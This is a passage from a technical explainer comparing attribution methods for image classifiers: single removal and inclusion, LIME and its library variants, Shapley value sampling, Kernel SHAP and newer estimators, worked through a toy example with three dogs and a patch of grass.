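If the classifier instead adds 0.8 only when all three dogs are visible, the full image still gives 0.9, and hiding any one dog lowers the output to 0.1. Each dog therefore scores 0.8. The grass still adds 0.1, so it scores 0.1 as before. The scores add up to 2.5, almost three times the output they are meant to explain.

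Each of these scores is correct on its own, because hiding any one dog really does cost 0.8. But it is the same 0.8 each time, and the sum counts it three times. For two segments i and j, the overlap is

I = v(N) − v(N \ {i}) − v(N \ {j}) + v(N \ {i, j})

and the fall from hiding both is score_i + score_j − I. For two dogs under the new rule, I = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, so hiding both costs 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. If I is negative, the segments back each other up, and hiding both costs more than the two scores suggest. If it is zero for every pair, larger groups can still be redundant, as in the original image, where any two dogs give I = 0.

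The simplest case of joint necessity is a model that multiplies two inputs. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁ · x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so single removal gives each input a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values, which average over many masks, give each input ½. Sarpong and Commey use the example to show that two explanations of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong if they are based on different comparisons.

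Single-removal scores are guaranteed to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, only if each segment adds the same amount regardless of which other segments are visible. The grass does this under both rules, so its score stays at 0.1. Additive behaviour is hard to count on in real photos, so these scores shouldn't be read as shares of the prediction.

### What single removal is good for

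Sometimes you only want to know the effect of hiding one part of an image. For example, an engineer may be worried about a sticker that will cover part of a road sign. Removing that part alone from the image tests nearly the same change. If the classifier still recognises the sign from the other parts, a score of zero is correct. Covert and colleagues likewise say that the shortcomings of each scoring method depend on what it is used for.

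The scores are easy to check. Each one is the difference between two outputs, with no random sampling or fitted model, so anyone with the same classifier, segment map and baseline gets the same number. Hiding only one segment at a time also limits missingness bias.

A score of zero means only that hiding the segment didn't change the output while all the others were visible. A segment that never affects the output, whatever else is hidden, always scores zero, but a segment that scores zero may still affect the output when others are hidden too, as in the example with the three dogs.

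### Adding one segment to an empty image

You can also start from the opposite end, with everything hidden, and show one segment at a time. Covert and colleagues give the formula for this single inclusion:

score_i = v({i}) − v(∅)

In the original dog image, showing any one dog alone raises the output from 0 to 0.8, so each dog scores 0.8, and the grass scores 0.1. Under the rule that needs all three dogs, each dog scores 0. Single removal gives the dogs the opposite scores, 0 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second. Removal measures whether the prediction depends on a segment when all the others are visible, while inclusion measures how much the segment raises the output by itself.

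A third rule shows the limits of both. Suppose that the classifier adds 0.8 if at least two dogs are visible.

| Dogs needed for the 0.8 | Each dog, hidden alone | Each dog, shown alone | Sum of all four scores, hidden alone | Sum of all four scores, shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Hiding a segment and also showing it alone reveals whether it has a substitute elsewhere in the image or depends on other segments. A segment with a substitute scores zero when hidden but high when shown alone, and the scores are reversed for one that depends on other segments.

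However, inclusion is harder to trust on a real CNN. If you show one square of a 196-square grid, more than 99% of the image is baseline, so the classifier may respond mainly to the fill. Even v(∅) may be far from zero, as Picard and colleagues' tests of baseline-only images suggest. This may be one reason why inclusion is rare. Covert and colleagues compare 26 methods, and only one of them scores features by single inclusion. That method trains a separate model on each feature and is mainly used to select features for a dataset.

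If a high output requires two of the three dogs, both tests give every dog a score of zero. Hiding one dog leaves two, which is enough, and showing one dog alone is never enough. Yet hiding any two dogs drops the output from 0.9 to 0.1. Only masks that hide several segments and leave several showing can show this effect, and LIME and Shapley value sampling both use such masks.

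## How does LIME turn random maskings into segment scores?

Some of LIME's random masks hide all three dogs and others leave only one visible, so LIME can detect the redundancy that removing one segment at a time misses. Whether it succeeds depends on settings that differ between the 2016 paper, LIME's own software and other libraries.

### The algorithm

For an image with n segments, LIME's software works like this:

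1. Draw N random masks. As Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, explain, each segment has a 50% chance of showing, independently of the others. The full image comes first in the list.
2. Build each masked image, classify it and record the output v_j.
3. Give each mask a weight π_j, which is higher the more of the image it shows.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the outputs, where z_i is 1 if segment i is showing and 0 if it is hidden.
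5. Report w_i as the score of segment i.

Step 4 finds the coefficients that minimise

Σ_j π_j · (v_j − g(z_j))² + λ · Σ_i w_i²

The first term is the weighted squared error. The second is the regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. Regression with this squared penalty is called ridge regression. If there are few masks, many sets of coefficients fit the outputs about equally well, and the penalty favours the smallest coefficients. It also pulls every score towards zero. In the dog example, with each of the 16 masks used once and weighted equally, λ = 1 shrinks every score by a fifth. With 1,000 masks, the same λ shrinks them by less than 1%, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of their analysis.

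Ribeiro and colleagues define the method more generally, allowing the explanation to be any simple model, such as a small decision tree, that keeps the sum of its weighted error and its complexity low. For images they used a linear model with at most K segments. They chose the segments with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets small ones to exactly zero, and then fitted their coefficients by least squares. For one photo, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar", the right answer, 0.24. With K = 10, the segments for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggested why the network had confused the two.

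Each model call returns the probabilities of all classes, so LIME can explain several classes from one set of masked images by fitting a separate regression for each. According to its documentation, LIME explains the top five classes by default. The software also highlights only the five segments with the highest positive scores by default, so users won't see evidence against a class unless they ask for it.

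### The locality kernel

The weights in step 3 come from the locality kernel. In LIME's software, a mask that shows k of the n segments gets the weight

π = exp(−D² / 2σ²), with D = 1 − √(k/n)

D is the cosine distance between the mask and the mask of all ones, and σ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on the number of visible segments, not their sizes. For the dog image, the full photo has a weight of 1, and masks with three, two and one visible segments have weights of 0.87, 0.50 and 0.14. If every segment is hidden, D is 1 and the weight is 0.0003.

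In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead suggest the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance for images and omit the 2 in the exponent. They also draw the number of visible segments first, with every number equally likely, and then choose which segments to show. With 50 segments, about a tenth of their masks would show 46 or more, whereas practically none would with the software's separate coin toss for each segment.

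### Same name, different procedures

Captum also offers a method called Lime, and its defaults differ from those of LIME's software on almost every point.

| Setting | LIME's own software | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | Quickshift superpixels | Each input value separately, unless the user supplies a segment map |
| Baseline | The segment's mean colour | Zero |
| Number of masks | 1,000 | 25 |
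| Distance | Cosine, between masks | Cosine, between pixel values |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Regression | Ridge, λ = 1 | Lasso, α = 0.01 |

With a zero baseline, Captum's cosine distance can't exceed 1, so its weights all lie between 0.61 and 1 and the kernel has little effect. Because Captum computes the distance from pixel values, masking a segment with large values changes it more than masking a segment of the same size with values near zero.

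Captum's default of 25 masks is also too few for most images. With 50 segments, the linear model has 51 unknown coefficients, which 25 outputs can't determine without the penalty. If the user forgets the segment map, Captum treats each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image as a separate segment. It prints a warning when there are more than 10,000 segments.

The lasso also shrinks the scores. Captum fits it with scikit-learn, where the penalty α reduces the size of every coefficient by 4α if all 16 masks count equally. With α = 0.01, each dog's score would fall from 0.20 to 0.16 and the grass's from 0.10 to 0.06. Any segment with an average effect of less than 0.04 would get zero. For a class probability spread over dozens of segments, that could remove most of the explanation.

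Captum's tutorial *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* shows the effect by explaining a ResNet-18's label "television" for a photo with four segments. Ordinary linear regression on 40 random masks gave the television the top score, 2.85. A lasso with α = 0.08, fitted to all 16 possible masks, gave it 2.53. The difference of about 0.317 is close to the 0.32 that 4α predicts, although the two fits used different sets of masks. The scores of the chairs and the border became zero, which the tutorial presents as an improvement because the result is easier to read. These scores are in logits. If LIME were explaining a probability instead, the same α would remove every score below 0.32, including all those in the dog example.

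The tutorial also replaces Captum's default kernel with one that uses straight-line distance and a width of 1,000. The photo with the television hidden then gets a weight of 0.97, almost the same as the full photo's weight. Straight-line distance grows with the number of pixels and the scale of their values, so a width that suits one image size can fail on another. Xplique, another explanation library, uses straight-line distance with a default width of 45, 150 masks and ridge regression. In Captum's formula, a width of 45 would give the photo without the television a weight of less than one millionth.

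DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* uses LIME's own software but sets the default kernel width to 25 instead of 0.25. All masks then have weights above 0.999, so the locality kernel has no effect in practice. Readers can't tell which of these procedures a study ran if its only description is "used LIME".

### The dog image with equal weights

The dog image has only 16 masks, so we can use each of them once and give them all the same weight. Without regularisation, the linear model is

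g(z) = 0.40 + 0.20 · (number of dogs showing) + 0.10 · (1 if the grass is showing)

Each dog scores 0.20 and the grass 0.10, whereas removing one segment at a time gave each dog a score of 0 and ranked the grass first.

The fit itself is poor. Here are the outputs with the grass hidden:

| Dogs showing | Classifier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
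| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Showing the grass adds 0.10 to every number in both columns. For the full image, the linear model gives 1.10, which isn't a possible probability, while the classifier gives 0.90. A linear model can't fit the classifier's output, which jumps when the first dog is shown and then stays flat.

According to LIME's README, one can nevertheless estimate the prediction without certain features by subtracting their scores from the original prediction. In its example, a text classifier gives "atheism" a probability of 0.58. The words "Host" and "NNTP" score 0.14 and 0.11, so the expected probability without them is about 0.33 (the README has 0.31). In a blog post in the same repository, which uses nearly the same numbers, the probability did fall to about the expected value. But the rule fails for the dogs. Subtracting one dog's score from 0.90 gives 0.70, but the classifier still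 outputs 0.90 when that dog is removed. Subtracting all three scores gives 0.30, but the classifier outputs 0.10 when all three dogs are removed.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's scores vary from run to run when the number of random masks is limited. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the scores settle around fixed values as the number of masks grows, and derived a formula for those values. Their bound is of little use for choosing N, because the number of masks it requires grows with n⁷ · exp(4/σ²). At the default kernel width, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many segments or the kernel is narrow. In their tests, 1,000 masks were enough to match the theory closely.

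The formula is simplest for a very wide kernel, which weights all masks equally. The score of segment i is then the average output with the segment showing minus the average output with it hidden. Written out over all settings of the other segments, that is

score_i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of segments that doesn't include i. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. For dog 1, the other three segments have eight possible settings. In two of them the other dogs are both hidden, and showing dog 1 adds 0.80. In the other six it adds nothing. The average is 0.20, which is the coefficient from the regression. (Captum's *KernelShap* describes how a different choice of weights makes the same regression produce Shapley values.)

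Averaging gives the dogs the same scores whether any one dog is enough or all three are necessary. Suppose that the classifier adds 0.80 only when all three dogs are visible. Showing dog 1 then helps only in the two settings where both other dogs are visible, so its average is 0.20, the same as when any one dog is enough. The linear model's prediction for the full image does differ between the two cases. It is 1.10 when any dog is enough and 0.50 when all three are necessary, although the actual output is 0.90 in both. If two dogs are needed, each scores 0.40, whereas single removal and single inclusion both gave zero.

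Garreau and Mardaoui studied the "every part is necessary" case with a shape detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one segment, that segment scores 1 and the rest score 0. If it is spread over p segments, each of those segments scores about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ with a wide kernel. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit, using five runs of 1,000 masks. They consider this sensible because only segments that contain part of the shape get credit, and they all get the same amount.

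However, the credit shrinks quickly as the shape spans more segments. Two segments get ½ each, which adds up to 1, but ten get only about 0.002 each, or 0.02 in total, even though the output depends on nothing else. Random masks rarely leave all ten visible at once, so the detector almost never switches on in LIME's samples. Garreau and Mardaoui also note that the score halves even if only a tiny corner of the shape falls in a second segment.

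The limit is easier to interpret for a model that outputs a weighted sum of pixel values. Each segment's score is then the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times its difference from the baseline, and the kernel width has no effect. This result led Garreau and Mardaoui to compare LIME with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the image. Integrated gradients, summed over each segment, should give scores similar to LIME's if the network is roughly linear between the baseline and the image.

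They compared the five highest-scoring segments on 1,000 images for each network, measuring overlap as the number of segments in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a network with one hidden layer had an overlap of 0.99, and deeper networks had 0.71 to 0.81. On full-sized photos, three standard CNNs had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.43, or roughly three shared segments out of five, where random lists would have about 0.05. The scores were quite different, so the linear approximation helps with the ranking but doesn't replace the masks. It also fails for models that aren't smooth.

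### What a narrow kernel does

As the kernel narrows, masks that hide two or more segments lose weight faster than the others, until only the full image and the n masks that hide one segment affect the fit. Without regularisation, the linear model fits these n + 1 outputs exactly because it has n + 1 coefficients. Hiding segment i lowers the linear model's output by w_i, so w_i equals the segment's single-removal score. Narrowing the kernel therefore moves LIME from the Banzhaf value to feature ablation and brings back the problem with the dogs. The table shows this change for the dog image, using all 16 masks without regularisation. R², explained below, is the usual measure of local fidelity.

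| Kernel width | Each dog | Grass | Linear model's output for the full image | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

At the default width of 0.25, the grass already ranks above the dogs. A user who changed only the width could conclude either that the classifier relies on the dogs or that it relies on the grass. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) similarly found in *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of LIME on tabular data, that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

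The grass score is also odd, because it drops to 0.07 at a width of 0.5 even though grass adds exactly 0.10 in every mask. At that width, the mask showing only grass has a weight of 0.61 and the empty mask has 0.14. Among the masks without dogs, which have low outputs, those showing grass therefore carry most of the weight, and the regression attributes part of the shortfall to the grass.

These figures are for an image with four segments. If the same photo had 46 more segments that never affect the output, the same width of 0.25 would give each dog a score of about 0.19 and the grass about 0.10, close to the values for equal weights. So the default kernel is narrow for 4 segments and wide for 50.

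### Is a half-hidden image local?

The kernel gives similar weights to nearly all random masks of 50 segments. About 97% of them show between 18 and 32 segments, and their weights range only from 0.28 to 0.73. The chance that a mask shows 45 or more is about two in a billion. The full image is included once with a weight of 1, but the other 999 masks have a combined weight of about 500. In practice, LIME's software therefore describes how the classifier behaves when about half of the photo's segments are hidden.

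For Ribeiro and colleagues, a local explanation has to match the classifier's behaviour near the image, and the kernel gives distant samples a low weight. The explanation is still local in a weaker sense, because every masked image comes from the same photo.

Narrowing the kernel wouldn't fix this unless LIME also drew its masks differently. At a width of 0.1, a half-hidden image has a weight of 0.014, but the sample still contains no nearly complete images, so most of the 1,000 model calls would simply get less weight. Choosing the mask size at random, as in the 2016 paper, would supply some nearly complete images.

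It is also unclear whether nearly complete images are better. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered, and measured how many of those words each method found. LIME found more than 90% on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect, as with the dogs.

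The drawback of random masking on images is missingness bias. Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept predicting "maze" and "crossword puzzle" on half-hidden images. The problem can appear even with one hidden segment. In Captum's tutorial, the network's top label was "jigsaw puzzle" when the television was filled in with zeros.

### What low local fidelity means

Local fidelity compares the linear model's outputs with the classifier's on the masked images. The usual measure is

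R² = 1 − Σ_j π_j (v_j − g(z_j))² / Σ_j π_j (v_j − v̄)²

where v̄ is the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the linear model does no better than always predicting the average. LIME's software returns R² with each explanation, along with the linear model's output for the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of this kind, since no linear explanation may be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image.

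A low R² means that the segments' effects don't simply add up, or that the output changes for reasons mostly unrelated to which segments are showing. It doesn't make the scores wrong as averages. With equal weights, R² for the dog image is only 0.45, but showing a dog still raises the output by exactly 0.20 on average. When R² is low, though, you can't predict the classifier's output for a particular mask by adding or subtracting the scores.

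R² can also fall while the fit improves. Going from equal weights to a kernel width of 0.25 lowers R² from 0.45 to 0.22, but it also halves the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.20 to 0.10 and moves the fitted model's output for the full image from 1.10 to 0.94, closer to the true 0.90. R² falls because the classifier's outputs vary less among masks close to the full image, so even a small error is large relative to that variation. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the mask that shows only the grass.

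A high R² doesn't guarantee useful scores either. At a width of 0.1, R² is almost exactly 1, yet every dog scores 0. The linear model correctly describes the effect of hiding one segment, but the user asked about the dogs. If there are fewer masks than segments, a regression with little or no penalty can also fit the outputs almost perfectly by chance. Testing the linear model on new masks would expose this overfitting.

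If R² is low, a more direct check is to hide the highest-scoring segments together and compare the classifier's output with the linear model's prediction. For the three dogs, the linear model with equal weights predicts 0.50 but the classifier outputs 0.10, so the dogs matter even more as a group than their scores indicate.

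## How does Shapley value sampling divide a prediction among segments?

With equal weights, LIME gave each dog a score of 0.20 and the grass 0.10. These scores add up to 0.70, but the classifier's output rises by 0.90 between the blank image and the full one. Shapley values add up to 0.90. The calculation starts with every segment hidden, reveals the segments one at a time in some order, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A segment's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

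The four segments of the dog image can be added in 24 orders. In each order, the first dog to appear raises the output by 0.8, the other two dogs add nothing, and the grass adds 0.1. Each dog comes before the other two in eight of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 0.8 × 8/24 = 0.267. The grass has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the four values sum to 0.9.

The number of orders grows quickly, to 3.6 million for ten segments. But a segment's credit depends only on which segments are already showing, and not on the order in which they appeared. We can therefore group the orders by the set S that comes before segment i:

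φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of segments that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in S come before i in a random order. As Sarpong and Commey explain, there are |S|! ways to arrange the segments before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

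For dog 1, only two sets matter. They are the empty set, with a weight of 1/4, and the grass alone, with a weight of 1/12. In both cases the dog adds 0.8, and 0.8 × (1/4 + 1/12) is again 0.267. (The Banzhaf value weights all the sets equally and gives 0.20.)

When a segment comes last in an ordering, its credit is its single-removal score, which is the score feature ablation gives it. When it comes first, its credit is its single-inclusion score. All n positions are equally likely, so each of these two scores has a weight of 1/n in the average.

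### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible value function. For an image, they are:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole change between the baseline image and the full image.
- **Symmetry.** Two segments get the same score if either one adds the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
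- **Null player.** A segment that never changes the output, whatever else is showing, scores 0.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, the scores for p(dog) − p(cat) are the scores for "dog" minus the scores for "cat".

Feature ablation satisfies the last three but not efficiency, since its scores for the dog image add up to only 0.1.

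The proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, starts with simple value functions. For each set T of segments, there is a function that equals 1 if all of T is visible and 0 otherwise. The null player axiom gives every segment outside T a score of 0. Symmetry and efficiency then give each segment inside T a score of 1/|T|. Every value function that is 0 for the blank image is a weighted sum of these simple functions, so linearity determines its scores too.

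The dog image needs eight blocks. The block for each single dog has a weight of 0.8, each pair of dogs −0.8, all three dogs 0.8, and the grass 0.1. Dog 1 gets the full weight of its own block, half the weight of each of its two pairs, and a third of the weight of the trio, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.267 = 0.267.

### Sampling random orders

Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible above about 20 features, because it needs the output for all 2ⁿ masks. Shapley value sampling uses a random selection of orders instead:

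1. Record v(∅), the output for the image with every segment hidden.
2. Draw a random order of the n segments.
3. Reveal the segments in that order. After each one, run the classifier and credit the segment with the change in the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for M orders.
5. Average each segment's credits.

Here are three orders for the dog image:

| Order | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 | Grass | Sum |
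|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 2, grass, dog 1, dog 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grass, dog 3, dog 1, dog 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog 2, dog 3, dog 1, grass | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every row adds up to 0.9 because the intermediate outputs cancel. If the order is a, b, c, d, the credits add up to

[v(a) − v(∅)] + [v(a,b) − v(a)] + [v(a,b,c) − v(a,b)] + [v(N) − v(a,b,c)] = v(N) − v(∅)

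The averages add up to the same total no matter how few orders you draw, so a correct total does not show that the individual scores are accurate. For example, after three orders, dog 1 scores 0 and dog 2 scores 0.533, although the classifier treats them identically.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Every order is equally likely, so a segment's expected credit in one random order equals its average credit over all orders, which is its Shapley value. Averaging the credits from M random orders reduces the spread without changing the expected value.

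### The size of the sampling error

In a single order, a dog gets 0.8 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.8 × √(1/3 × 2/3) = 0.377. The standard error of the average over M orders is 0.377/√M, so halving it takes four times as many orders. It is about 0.075 after 25 orders and 0.038 after 100.

After 25 orders, the typical error in a dog's score is more than a quarter of its true value. The difference between two dogs' scores is even less certain, because in each order, credit that goes to one dog can't go to another. The standard error of that difference is 0.13, so two identical dogs could easily get scores that far apart. The ranking of dogs above grass is more reliable. A given dog falls below the grass only if it comes first among the dogs in three or fewer of the 25 orders, which happens about 1.5% of the time.

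The grass has no sampling error, because it adds 0.1 in every order. The error is generally largest for segments whose effect depends most on which other segments are visible. You can estimate each segment's error from the spread of its credits, without more model calls.

More orders don't reduce missingness bias, because the early steps of every order show only a few segments surrounded by baseline.

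### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reached the same scores through a regression like LIME's. They call their framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and this method Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model to the outputs for many masks, without regularisation, and gives a mask that shows k of the n segments the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

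where C(n, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k segments. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = n, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on the blank image and the full image. This enforces efficiency. If the regression includes all 2ⁿ masks, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

Here are the weights for an image with four segments, next to those of LIME's software. Only the ratios within a column matter.

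| Segments showing | LIME, kernel width 0.25 | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | Infinite |

LIME's weights rise steadily as more of the image is visible, whereas Kernel SHAP weights nearly blank and nearly complete images alike and gives half-hidden ones the least weight. The difference grows with the number of segments. If you draw masks of 50 segments in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights, about 23% show or hide exactly one segment, and only about 14% show between 18 and 32 segments, the range that contains nearly all of LIME's masks.

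On the dog image, Kernel SHAP's linear model correctly gives 0 for the blank image and 0.90 for the full one, whereas LIME's model with equal weights gets both wrong. But Kernel SHAP's model fits worse than LIME's when only some segments are showing. With one dog showing, the classifier gives 0.80, LIME's model predicts 0.60 and Kernel SHAP's predicts 0.27.

Lundberg and Lee say that LIME's kernel is chosen heuristically and doesn't recover the Shapley values. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), tested whether any reasonable kernel would give similar results, and found that the choice of kernel strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided.

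Unlike sampling orders, Kernel SHAP uses every mask to help estimate every score. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it was more accurate for the same number of model calls, particularly with a penalty on the coefficients. However, its error is harder to analyse when it uses only a sample of the masks. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) addresses this with an unbiased version, confidence intervals and a rule for when to stop sampling.

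### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Many newer estimators use paired sampling, in which you follow each mask with its complement, the mask that shows exactly the segments the other one hides. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this often helps. They split the value function into two parts:

odd part = [v(S) − v(N \ S)] / 2

even part = [v(S) + v(N \ S)] / 2

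The even part is the same for a mask and its complement, and it has no effect on the Shapley value. It adds some amount to segment i's credit when i joins the set S, and subtracts the same amount when i joins the set of all other segments outside S. Both cases are equally likely, so they cancel. A regression on paired masks separates the even and odd parts, so variation in the even part no longer affects the scores.

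When you sample orders, you can get the same pairing by following each order with its reverse. In the dog image, the first dog in an order gets the credit, and the last dog gets it when the order is reversed. The standard error after 100 orders then falls from 0.038 to 0.027. But if the classifier needs two dogs, the middle dog gets the credit in both directions, so the reversed order adds no information about the dogs and the standard error rises to 0.053. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing isn't guaranteed to help.

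Their method, OddSHAP, fits a tree-based model to the outputs for paired masks, uses it to find the groups of segments with the strongest joint effects, and runs a regression on the odd part alone. They tested it on eight tasks, including an image classifier with a 4 × 4 grid of squares. With 16 segments, they could compute the exact values from all 65,536 masks. The table shows the mean squared error for the image task after about 1,700 model calls.

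| Estimator | Approach | Error (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Average over random orders | 12 |
| LeverageSHAP | Kernel SHAP with better sampling | 3.5 |
| PolySHAP | Regression that includes joint effects of up to three segments | 3.8 |
| OddSHAP | Regression on the odd part | 1.3 |
| RegressionMSR | Tree-based model with a correction | 1.0 |
| FFD-RD | Fixed set of masks, ignores joint effects of five or more segments | 53 |

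The error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so it would need about nine times as many model calls to match OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but on images it did no better than RegressionMSR. FFD-RD performed poorly, although it did very well on tree-based models. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that joint effects of five or more features are negligible in tree-based models but not in deep networks.

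*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) also fits a model with joint effects of up to three features. On an ImageNet task with 14 features, its estimator had a larger error than some other methods with very few masks, but with more masks its error was clearly smaller than that of Kernel SHAP and two other methods. Across all the paper's tasks, no method was always best.

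Both studies used few segments, and the image classifier that Fumagalli and colleagues tested was a vision transformer, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a CNN and 50 superpixels. A model with all joint effects of up to three segments has 469 coefficients for 14 segments but 20,875 for 50, and a unique fit requires at least that many masks. OddSHAP avoids this problem by including only selected joint effects, but with fewer than ten masks per segment it skips the regression and relies on the tree-based model.

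Scoring fewer segments also saves computation. In *IMACS*, Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022) divided each image into 16 squares and computed Shapley values for only five of them, with blur as the baseline. They tested this on a flower classifier trained with a watermark on half of its sunflower photos. The squares with the watermark often scored higher than parts of the sunflowers, which exposed the planted shortcut. However, they chose the five squares with a gradient-based method, which requires access to the network's internals. If this method overlooks an important segment, that segment never gets a Shapley value.

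### Do the axioms settle the matter?

Lundberg and Lee argue that their uniqueness theorem is a strong reason to use Shapley values for every explanation of this additive form. The theorem's conditions differ slightly from Shapley's. The most important is consistency, which requires that a segment's score not fall if the model changes so that the segment adds at least as much as before to every set. They treat symmetry as redundant, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states a restricted form of it as a separate condition in its version of the theorem.

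Shapley values are unique only for a given value function, which the user defines by choosing the segments, the baseline and the output. Suppose that, with a different baseline, the model still gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 when every dog in the dog image is hidden. Each dog then adds at most 0.5 instead of 0.8, and its Shapley value falls from 0.267 to 0.167. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. Merging or splitting segments also changes the scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several published ways of defining the value function and concludes that their differing results make the uniqueness claim "meaningless".

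They also show that an axiom can hold for v and fail for the model. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of ten features. When they defined v(S) as the average prediction over patients with similar values for the features in S, the seven unused features got non-zero scores. An unused feature can be correlated with a used one, so knowing its value changes the average. With a fixed baseline, all seven scored 0.

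Inpainting can cause the same problem in images. If revealing a patch of snow changes what the inpainter draws elsewhere, the snow can get a nonzero score even if the classifier ignores those pixels. Anyone who relies on the null player axiom to show that a classifier ignores a segment therefore needs a fixed baseline.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tries to settle the choice of value function with further axioms for the function itself. These axioms determine a unique function, which combines the model's output with the probability density of the data. But that function still depends on a baseline, and using it on photos would require estimating how probable each masked image is.

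The other objection is to the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a value function that is zero unless every feature is present, so each feature gets an equal share whatever its value. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive when features interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean.

Splitting credit equally among interchangeable segments is a convention about fair shares, and it doesn't describe how the classifier combines them. In the dog image, each dog gets 0.267 whether the classifier needs one dog, two or all three. The axioms require this because the dogs are interchangeable and their values must sum to 0.8. But hiding one dog leaves the prediction unchanged under the first two rules and lowers it by 0.8 under the third. The rules "any dog" and "all dogs" also have the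 same odd part, so no method that depends on the odd part alone can distinguish them.

The sampled orders contain the missing information. If one dog is enough, a dog gets the 0.8 credit only when no other dog is showing, whereas if all three are needed, it gets the credit only when both others are showing. A user who keeps the individual credits, not just their average, can tell these cases apart without more model calls.

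Joint effects can also matter when you select the top segments. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) estimated Shapley values for 100 images with about 250 SLIC segments each, using 5,000 samples per image. It then compared the ten highest-scoring segments with ten selected using its own method, which aims to limit synergy, the effect of segments in combination. The second group's total Shapley value was 27% lower on average, but its synergy was 89% lower.

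Defenders of the Shapley value can accept much of this. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves recommend it with an explicit baseline and prove a uniqueness result for that version. They see efficiency as part of the task, since the aim is to divide the whole difference between two outputs. They defend linearity because an attribution forces a linear form on the model, so it should at least preserve any existing linear structure. Sarpong and Commey add that stating the axioms turns a dispute about which explanation is correct into a choice that users can discuss openly.

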